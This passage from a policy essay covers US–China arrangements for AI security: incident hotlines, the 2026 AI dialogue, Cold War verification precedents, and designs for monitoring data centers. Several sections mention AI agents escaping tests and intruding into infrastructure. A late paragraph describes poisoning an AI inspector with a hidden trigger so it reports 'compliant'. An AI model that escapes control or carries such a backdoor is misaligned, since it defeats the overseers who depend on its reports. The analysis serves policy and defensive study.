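The accord therefore offers some evidence that rivals can limit what they hack when the rule is narrow and one side threatens penalties. But it would fit AI badly, because whether a theft broke the accord depended on what the thief meant to do with the secrets. A frontier model's weights would be useful to both companies and armies. A state that stole them could say it had acted for national security, and the victim would have trouble proving otherwise. A rule against tampering avoids this problem, because corrupting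 a training run breaks the rule whatever the motive.

#### The Carnegie proposal

In 2017 Tim Maurer, Ariel Levite and George Perkovich, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed a rule of this kind for banks in *Toward a Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data*. States would promise not to manipulate financial institutions' data or algorithms, wherever these were stored, and to help when another state asked them to stop such manipulation from their territory. The proposal did not cover spying, because intelligence agencies would not have given it up.

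They argued that because banks trade with one another all over the world, a government that corrupted a rival's records might start a panic that reached its own economy. States had also shown some restraint. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States reportedly planned to freeze Saddam Hussein's bank accounts by hacking but dropped the idea for fear of wider damage. North Korea, which has much less to lose from financial disorder, is an exception. American prosecutors say its hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016.

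G20 finance ministers took up part of the idea in March 2017. They warned that malicious hacking could endanger financial stability and promised to make their institutions more resilient, but did not promise to refrain from manipulating data. If governments would not make that promise about the financial system they all use, they would probably be more reluctant to make it about a rival's training run.

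China and the United States both depend on the banking system, but China would lose little if an American training run failed, and might gain a great deal. Both countries would suffer, however, if a capable model escaped its controls and spread through the internet. The Carnegie argument therefore applies much better to safety systems than to laboratories as a whole. Its duty to assist could also be useful for laboratories, since a state could help to stop tampering from its territory without accepting responsibility for it.

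### Hotlines before AI

Other agreements are meant to help governments talk after an incident. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States and Russia but not China, adopted eleven voluntary confidence-building measures for cyber matters in 2013 and five more in 2016. Members name contact points, share information about threats and national policies, and can ask for consultations when they fear a misunderstanding.

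Members did appoint contacts and test the lines between them, so officials in many countries now know whom to call. This can help when both sides want to avoid a conflict, but it could not stop Russia from starting one. In February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems there and elsewhere in Europe. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia.

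The United States and Russia set up their own cyber channels in June 2013. Their emergency response teams would exchange technical warnings. Officials could send urgent questions about incidents through the centers the two countries had used since the 1980s to avoid nuclear accidents. A direct telephone line connected the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official in Moscow. A working group created at the same time stopped meeting after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, but the channels stayed open.

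In October 2016 the Obama administration used the nuclear centers' link to warn Russia against interfering further in the American election. Russia denied interfering both before and after the warning. American officials saw no large attack on voting systems on election day, but nobody outside the Russian government knows whether one had been planned. The link let Washington send a clear warning quickly, but it gave Washington no way to check Russia's denial.

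A hotline also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina in February 2023, the American defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. Beijing may have wanted to show displeasure, or its officials may not have agreed on what to say. Either could happen after an intrusion at a laboratory.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

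The US and Chinese governments held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024 but did not hold another for more than two years, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Trump and Xi agreed to resume the dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. At that stage, the US was mainly concerned with misuse of AI by others. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep models away from nonstate actors.

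*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, before Xi's visit to Washington in September, American negotiators proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security. The summit produced a short text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives the American and Chinese versions. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about the technology's dangers and advantages, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a "communication channel for AI incidents" but is otherwise almost identical.

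"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and the White House said the two sides had agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference hardly matters for the channel, but it shows that the two governments could describe the same meeting differently within a day, even though both were in a good mood and had the text in front of them.

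Their larger aims differ more. Beijing wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, as its spokesman repeated two days after the announcement (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said he would share little with China because the United States was ahead: "I'm not looking to open it up." His reluctance would be an immediate obstacle to any rule requiring either side to describe its safety systems to the other.

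In November, before the leaders met again, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Shared testing methods could help laboratories on both sides prevent accidents, but they would not limit what intelligence agencies do to those laboratories.

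Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). If China understands this in the same way, it goes further than the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

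Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that at the end of November neither government had explained how the understanding on military AI would work. The leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

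None of these statements contains a promise to stay out of the other side's laboratories or leave their controls alone. Requiring humans to take part in military decisions would not prevent sabotage, since an officer could order it. The incident channel is still the closest thing to a rule about intrusion.

### What counts as an incident, and who answers

Neither the U.S. nor China has publicly defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash.

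The definition of "incident" affects who would use the channel. If it means an accident, such as an AI agent escaping from a test, each government has some reason to report its own. If it includes theft by criminals, both governments can cooperate against a third party. Bessent's examples, agents that nobody can control and dangerous capabilities reaching nonstate groups, were of these kinds. A foothold in a laboratory is different because one of the two governments probably put it there. The wording of the September agreement neither includes nor excludes such a foothold.

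It is also unclear who would answer. China's commerce ministry said the dialogue would come under the existing trade talks, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). In an earlier round of AI talks, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side (Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*). Trade officials meet often and have good reason to keep relations calm. But they do not run spies and may not know whether their own country's agencies are inside a foreign laboratory, so even a sincere denial from a vice premier would be weak evidence.

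The leaders planned a separate memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. If a military unit had placed the foothold, a call on the military line might reach people who knew about it, but they would be even less free to discuss it. Governments could waste the first hours of a crisis deciding which line to use.

The American end has a further weakness, because the government can share only what it knows. In November, Trump's AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that used AI, but the administration had not announced any mandatory reporting (IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*). AI companies have often taken weeks or months to disclose their agents' escapes. If Chinese officials called about an American agent in their networks, the person in Washington might know nothing about it.

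### How could either side show that it was not attacking?

In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November 2026, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagined an incident like OpenAI's in which AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He called a hotline "a step in the right direction" but thought it unclear "how Beijing or Washington would assure the other a deliberate attack was not underway". Tsinghua CISS, a center for security studies in Beijing, has published a similar warning that governments that deeply distrust each other could easily mistake AI-enabled incidents for intentional escalation.

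The caller could best convince the victim that the intrusion was an accident by giving up whatever a real attacker would want to keep. It could hand over the list of machines the agents had entered, the passwords they had stolen, the software flaws they had used and copies of their instructions. The victim could check the first three against its own records and close every way in. Saying that it was an accident would not be enough, because an attacker would say so too. Stopping the agents at an agreed time would not be enough either, because it would confirm the victim's fear that the caller controlled them.

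This answers LaRoche's question when the incident was an accident and the caller knows what happened. In the first week after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could not have provided such a list, because it did not yet know that its agents were responsible. A government might also refuse to hand over software flaws that its own agencies were using, and a laboratory might refuse to reveal how it tests its models.

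It does not help much when the intrusion was deliberate spying. The intruder could hand over the same list, but it would have to admit to the intrusion and would lose its access. Both governments also have standing policies against discussing such operations. China denies that it is behind Volt Typhoon, and the United States has never acknowledged Stuxnet.

### What a hotline could do after a foothold is found

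Security staff at an American laboratory might find a foothold in its training systems that investigators suspect is China's. Before anyone calls the Chinese government, the laboratory should save a clean checkpoint where the intruder cannot reach it and prepare to cut off the intruder's access. The call would alert the intruder that it had been found, and if it was undecided about using the foothold, it might do so while it still could.

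The Americans would learn almost nothing by asking China whether it was responsible, because a government would deny it whether guilty or innocent. They would do better to send a message that let China withdraw its people without admitting anything. They might say that they had found access that someone could use to damage a training run, that they would treat it as espionage if nothing changed, and that they would respond differently to any damage.

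A withdrawal would be some evidence that the intruder was only spying. In the earlier crisis example, a government that found write access put the chance of an attack at 50 percent. Suppose that 80 percent of spies would remove their tools within two days of the message, as would 30 percent of would-be attackers. The government's estimate should then fall to 27 percent if the tools disappeared and rise to 78 percent if they stayed. The lower figure is still above the 20 percent at which that government would have disabled the intruder's networks, so the message would reduce the danger without ending it. The government also could hardly be certain that all the tools were gone.

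| Use of the line | What it could achieve | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| **Describing one's own next steps** | Keep the rival from mistaking an emergency shutdown or a search for preparations to attack | The caller reveals some of its plans |
| **Warning against damage** | Make the threshold for retaliation clearer | The rival may think it a bluff |
| **Asking for help with a server on the rival's territory** | Stop an intruder whom neither government directs | The rival may delay, or destroy evidence |
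| **Asking whether the rival is responsible** | Very little | Innocent and guilty governments would both say no |
| **Promising that a foothold is only for spying** | Reassure a victim that already trusts the caller | The caller must admit to spying, and cannot prove the promise |

The first use in the table is probably the most valuable. A rival with a second foothold may think a laboratory is preparing to retaliate when it halts its training run, cuts its outside connections and calls in a military cyber unit. The victim can explain these steps in advance, and the rival can compare the explanation with what it sees, without either side having to discuss the original intrusion.

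The line would be least useful in a case like Turla's theft of Iranian tools. If China had a foothold for spying and a third country used it to corrupt the run, Chinese officials would have information that could prevent retaliation against the wrong party. But to share that information, they would have to admit that the foothold was theirs and persuade Washington that someone else had done the damage. They might reasonably conclude that confessing would make things worse.

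Officials could agree on some of this in advance. They might choose a phrase, such as "activity of concern on your networks", and agree that using it would not be an accusation and replying to it would not be an admission. They could require a reply within a few hours, even if it said only that someone was looking into the matter. They could also exchange the names of deputies, so that a failure to answer would be deliberate and not due to someone's absence. These arrangements are easy enough to try while relations are fairly good, and officials would need to practice them, because the first real call might come when a laboratory had only days left in its training run.

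## Could states consent to being monitored, as they did in the Cold War?

States could consent to some monitoring of their AI data centers, starting with satellites, power meters and human inspectors, but they could hardly consent to network intrusion. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union came to accept each other's spy satellites, largely because a satellite can count missile silos but cannot damage them. An intruder in a training system, by contrast, can often do damage.

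### How spying from above became acceptable

On May 1, 1960, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane in Soviet airspace and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. Two weeks later, at a summit in Paris, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev demanded an apology. President Eisenhower replied that he had suspended the flights but would not apologize, and the exchange ended the summit, according to the National Park Service. The State Department's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960* says the leaders had planned to discuss Germany and a possible arms control or test ban treaty. The United States had flown the planes largely to count Soviet bombers and missiles, so a mission with a defensive purpose ended talks that might have made both sides safer.

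That August an American satellite returned its first photographs of the Soviet Union. Satellites could do what the U-2 did without entering another country's airspace, but it was unclear whether they were legal. The National Security Council's *NSC Action 2454*, an American policy paper from the early 1960s, said that there was "no settled regime of law governing activities in outer space". The United States would have to argue from analogies and from what states were starting to do. The Soviet Union argued that espionage was illegal wherever a state did it. In a United Nations committee, one delegate complained that Washington had tried to hide up to twenty launches of satellites meant to photograph other countries.

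Moscow's position softened as it built satellites of its own and had a program to protect. In *Soviet Outer Space Policy*, a secret memorandum written for the US secretary of state around 1964, Hughes reported that Soviet leaders privately accepted satellite reconnaissance "as a fact of life" while still calling it illegal in public. Khrushchev had also begun to suggest in private that satellites made other disarmament inspections and American flights over Cuba unnecessary. According to another American memorandum, in the State Department's published records, his remarks did "a great deal to legitimize satellite reconnaissance", although officials suspected that he mainly wanted to stop the flights over Cuba.

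The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 gave a legal basis to spy satellites, which states had already tolerated without a formal agreement. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* describes the treaty as a trade in which the United States accepted a package of obligations in return for the right to orbit spy satellites over other countries without their permission. The whole process took years, and governments that expect a decisive AI model within a year or two may not have that long.

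### The promises of 1972

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, limited missile defenses. The *Interim Agreement on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1972), part of the talks known as SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, researchers had worked intensively on ways to verify such agreements without access to the other side's territory.

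Article XII of the ABM Treaty and Article V of the Interim Agreement contain the same three promises. Each side would check the other with its own "national technical means of verification", used in line with international law. Neither would interfere with the other's lawful use of those means. And neither would deliberately conceal anything in a way that impeded verification.

The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* points out that "national technical means" was a euphemism for reconnaissance satellites. The phrase also covered instruments such as radars and listening posts. The euphemism let both governments protect their satellites without discussing them. The United States did not officially acknowledge that it had any until 1978, six years after signing treaties that depended on them.

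The promises covered only lawful monitoring, so a state could not use them to defend a spy plane in its rival's airspace. Neither side had to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that had always worked under a roof could keep it. This worried the American delegation, which made a formal statement stressing that the rule against concealment applied to submarines in port or being completed.

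Both agreements sent ambiguous cases to a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials could ask about something odd without accusing anyone of cheating. They could also discuss accidental interference with the other side's monitoring. In one case, the Soviet Union objected to shelters that American crews had put over missile silos during construction work, and the United States eventually made them smaller. An AI agreement would need a similar body, since either cheating or a blown fuse could stop a power meter from working.

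### When satellites could not see enough

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to the ground. Both superpowers listened to each other's telemetry to learn what new missiles could do. In July 1978 the Soviet Union used a complex code to hide the data from tests over the Pacific, according to Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact*. The two sides were then negotiating SALT II, which would limit the qualities of missiles as well as their numbers, and satellite cameras could not measure those qualities.

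*Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (1978) describes Cyrus Vance's attempt that December to settle the matter with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. Gromyko accepted that neither side should withhold telemetry in a way that impeded verification, but he did not admit that encryption could have that effect. *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978) reports that the next day Vance told Gromyko that a repeat of "the 29 July practice" would impede verification, and Gromyko did not contradict him.

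SALT II, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), allowed either side to encrypt its telemetry except when doing so impeded verification. The exception was hard to enforce because, to complain, the United States would have had to tell Moscow which data it needed, and so reveal what it could intercept. An American opponent of the treaty, interviewed for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, called the compromise a "Catch 22".

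AI laboratories encrypt almost everything, for good reason. If an agreement banned encryption only "when it impedes verification", states would often have disputes like the one over telemetry. A workable agreement would have to list in advance the few measurements that laboratories must leave unencrypted, such as the total computation done in a month.

SALT II dealt better with the problem of aircraft that looked alike. Some bombers could carry long-range cruise missiles and similar-looking ones could not, so the treaty relied on "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that showed what an aircraft could do. The Soviet Union agreed to modify 31 tanker aircraft within six months so that they would look different from bombers in satellite images. Where the sides could not create a visible difference, they sometimes assumed the worst, as when they counted every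 launcher at two Soviet missile fields as holding missiles with several warheads.

The superpowers were thus deliberately creating what Jervis called distinguishability. States could do something similar with data centers. Chips working together on a large training run exchange data constantly and need very fast connections. If a site was meant only for serving customers, a company could build it with slow connections between groups of chips, and the agreement could count any site with fast connections between groups as a training site. However, serving the largest models also requires fast connections among some chips, so engineers would have to find a limit that hindered training much more than serving customers.

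### Open Skies and the state of the treaties

Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the superpowers let each other photograph their territory from aircraft. Moscow refused, but the idea returned at the end of the Cold War as the Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in effect from 2002. Members could fly unarmed planes over one another's whole territory at short notice. The host could examine the plane and its sensors beforehand and send its own people on the flight. The treaty limited how sharp the pictures could be, and every member could get copies of them.

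The Open Skies Treaty is in some ways a better model for monitoring AI than satellites are, because the observed country could inspect the sensors. It also shows how such arrangements can end. The United States withdrew in November 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights, and Russia left in December 2021.

Most of the older agreements are gone too. The Interim Agreement had a five-year term, and the US Senate never approved SALT II. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left the ABM Treaty the following June, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. China never joined any of these agreements. It accepts international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it is used to some monitoring, but it has never had an arrangement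 like SALT with the United States.

### Does AI meet the same conditions?

The satellite bargain had three things in its favor, and AI shares them only in part.

| What made the bargain work | Satellites and missiles | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| **The monitor could look but not touch** | A camera in orbit cannot damage a silo | A network intruder often can damage a training run, but a power meter cannot |
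| **Both sides had the means** | Each had satellites by the mid-1960s and wanted to protect them | Both have satellites and hackers, but American companies design most of the best chips |
| **What they counted was large and visible** | Silos, submarines and bombers | Data centers are visible, but their purpose and the algorithms they run are not |

The promises of 1972 would make no sense for network intrusion, because an intruder can often use a spy's access for sabotage and cannot prove that it will not. If the United States promised not to interfere with China's monitoring, and China monitored by hacking, an American laboratory that found a foothold would have to leave it open. If the United States also promised not to conceal anything, the laboratory might have to weaken its encryption, which would help criminals as much as China. Tolerance of satellite reconnaissance could turn into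 a treaty right because neither side lost anything by leaving the other's satellites alone. That is not true of network intrusion, although spying through networks today resembles satellite reconnaissance in the early 1960s in that the law is unsettled and both sides do it without admitting it.

The second condition depends partly on bargaining. Moscow accepted satellites once it had its own, and Beijing would be slow to accept a system that depended on American chips or protected an American lead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests credible promises of non-aggression or a share in AI's benefits as possible ways for states to move from threats of sabotage to a verified agreement. The 2026 talks between the United States and China have produced no public agreement on monitoring.

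The negotiators of 1972 based their limits on what satellites could count. They allowed the Soviet Union 62 modern missile submarines with 950 launchers on them, but did not try to count the missiles in storage. An AI agreement could likewise limit chips and large data centers. But a better algorithm makes every permitted chip more useful, whereas a stored missile was of little use without a launcher.

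### What an AI monitor would need

A state would have good reason to accept a monitor in its data centers only if the device could not harm them, and its rival would have reason to trust the device only if the host could not fool it. These concerns lead to four requirements.

The monitor must only be able to read, and a software setting is not enough to ensure this because someone can change it. The device could instead send its readings out through a one-way link, such as a light transmitter inside the building and a receiver outside, with no physical path for commands to come back.

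The agreement must also limit what the monitoring device can access. A program running on the training machines might copy a model, but a meter on the main power cable cannot, whatever its makers intended. The agreement should specify what the device measures, how often, and how much data it may send.

The host must be able to inspect the monitoring equipment, as countries inspected the aircraft under Open Skies. This means taking the devices apart and reading their code rather than relying on the manufacturer's description.

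Finally, the host must not be able to fake the readings. This conflicts with the host's right to inspect the device, because a host that knows exactly how a device works also knows how to deceive it. One solution is for the monitoring state to supply identical devices in pairs. The host picks one of each pair at random and takes it apart, and both sides watch as technicians install and seal the other. Nobody reuses a device that the host has opened.

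### Comparing the methods

The table compares five kinds of monitoring with these requirements.

| Method | Only reads? | Bounded reach? | Can the host inspect it? | Hard to fake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Remote sensing** | Yes | Yes, it sees only the outside | No, but it has little need to | Fairly, since buildings and heat are hard to hide |
| **Power monitoring** | Yes, if it cannot switch the supply | Yes | Yes | Partly, since a site can waste power to hide a pattern |
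| **Chip-based reporting** | Only without remote shutdown | Depends on the design | With difficulty | Unproven against a state that owns the chip |
| **On-site inspection** | Mostly, if the host escorts the inspectors | Depends on where they may go | Yes, it can search them and their equipment | Fairly, at declared sites |
| **Confidentiality-preserving AI inspectors** | Yes, on an isolated machine | Yes, if only short answers leave the machine | In principle, but hidden behavior is hard to find | Only if the host supplies genuine records |

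Remote sensing is ready now, and neither side needs the other's permission to use it. It can find large data centers that a state has not declared, but it cannot show what the chips are doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, says that monitoring a site's power, heat and network traffic from the perimeter would provide only "some clues".

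A monitor can use a power meter to calculate the maximum amount of computing at a site. If each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, uses 1.5 kilowatts, a site drawing 100 megawatts can run about 67,000 chips. A meter accurate to one percent would miss about 670 of them. The meter would be less useful for detecting a training run, because the host could run useless calculations to keep power demand steady. Measurements of traffic between groups of chips would be harder for the host to explain away, but they would put its secrets at greater risk.

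Chips could also record how much work they had done and, at intervals, a short fingerprint of the weights they were processing. If the monitoring state doubted the records, the laboratory could repeat a randomly chosen piece of the training on a neutral machine and show that the fingerprints matched. This would be far more informative than a power meter. But many chips in use were not built to keep such records, and no one has publicly shown that the records would be safe from tampering by a state that could take the chips apart.

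The draft treaty goes further and would let an international council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. That would serve the treaty's purpose of enforcing a ban on dangerous training, but it violates the read-only requirement. Anyone who stole or misused the council's authority could stop a country's AI projects at once. States that want monitoring to calm their fear of sabotage should keep reporting and shutdown in separate systems, or leave out remote shutdown.

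Human inspectors are the most practical way to fill these gaps. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that many ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible, but that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centers, could often substitute for them. The 2025 draft likewise calls for continuous on-site verification of declared chip clusters. Where the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors could check that they stayed off.

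Such intrusive inspection has precedents. Under a 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American plant in Utah for the same period. The draft treaty also compares its plan with American meat plants, which cannot slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present. These plants show that companies can operate under constant supervision, but their inspectors do not work for a rival power that would like to copy the product.

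An AI inspector might reduce that problem. Both governments would examine an AI model and load it onto an isolated computer at the laboratory. The laboratory would give it confidential records, the model would answer a few agreed questions, and technicians would then erase the machine. If the model could give only 20 yes-or-no answers, it could reveal at most 20 bits, compared with about eight trillion in the one-terabyte model described earlier. That is too little to describe a new training method, though even one answer, such as whether a training run had exceeded a certain size, might be valuable.

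AI inspectors are probably the method furthest from use. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden trigger in the models they tested, so whoever trained the inspector might have taught it to answer "compliant" whenever it saw a certain phrase. The host might also withhold records or write them to mislead the inspector. METR also described the AI agents in its own work as "often-unreliable." At first, states could use AI inspectors to choose which records human inspectors should look at, and leave humans to decide whether a country had broken the agreement.

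### Could the inspectors' tools become footholds?

A state might use inspection as cover for spying or sabotage. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the monitoring system that United Nations weapons inspectors used in Iraq. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers proposed that exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The suspicion alone could make Beijing refuse American-made monitoring hardware.

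Random inspection is likely to catch widespread tampering but can easily miss a single bad device. Suppose a rival supplies 20 devices and the host takes apart ten at random. If five contain a hidden transmitter, the host has less than a 2 percent chance of missing all five. If only one does, the host has a 50 percent chance of missing it, and one may be all the rival needs. The host therefore also needs protection that works when inspection misses a bad device. A power meter outside the laboratory's network, with a one-way link, cannot alter a training run even if its maker is hostile. The risk is much harder to remove from chips and from software on the training machines, which is a reason to begin with meters and inspectors.

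### Would monitoring miss better algorithms?

Counting chips does not reveal improvements in training methods. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued, a fixed limit on computing would, after two years, allow models that would originally have needed eight times the limit. To keep the limit equally strict, states would have to cut it by about 65 percent a year, and companies would resist.

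Monitoring computing would still be useful, because the strongest models need many chips as well as good methods. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says rivals can probably see a good deal while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change. States could partly make up for what this monitoring misses by testing finished models and interviewing researchers. But none of these measures would reliably expose a secret breakthrough before a laboratory used it, so a government that feared a sudden leap would still have a reason to spy.

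### Would states keep spying anyway?

States that agreed to monitoring would almost certainly keep spying on each other, as both superpowers did after 1972, but the monitoring could make intrusion less worthwhile. In the earlier example, a state had a 50 percent chance of stealing information worth 100. It broke in because the expected gain of 50 exceeded the expected loss of 10. If monitoring already supplied nine-tenths of that information, the expected gain would fall to 5 and the state would stay out. This may be why Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang include transparency into data centers among the measures that would keep MAIM stable, although it would work only if the agreed measurements covered most of what the rival wanted to know.

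Intrusions that continued under an agreement would look more threatening. Suppose that, before the agreement, 90 of every 100 footholds in training systems are for spying and 10 are for attack. If monitoring removes the need for 60 of the spying footholds and none of the attack footholds, 40 will remain, and a quarter of those will be for attack. Using the earlier figures for write access, a government that found an intruder able to change files would then put the chance of attack at 33 percent instead of 14, above the 20 percent at which it would react. States negotiating a monitoring agreement would therefore also need to settle what they would do when one caught the other spying.
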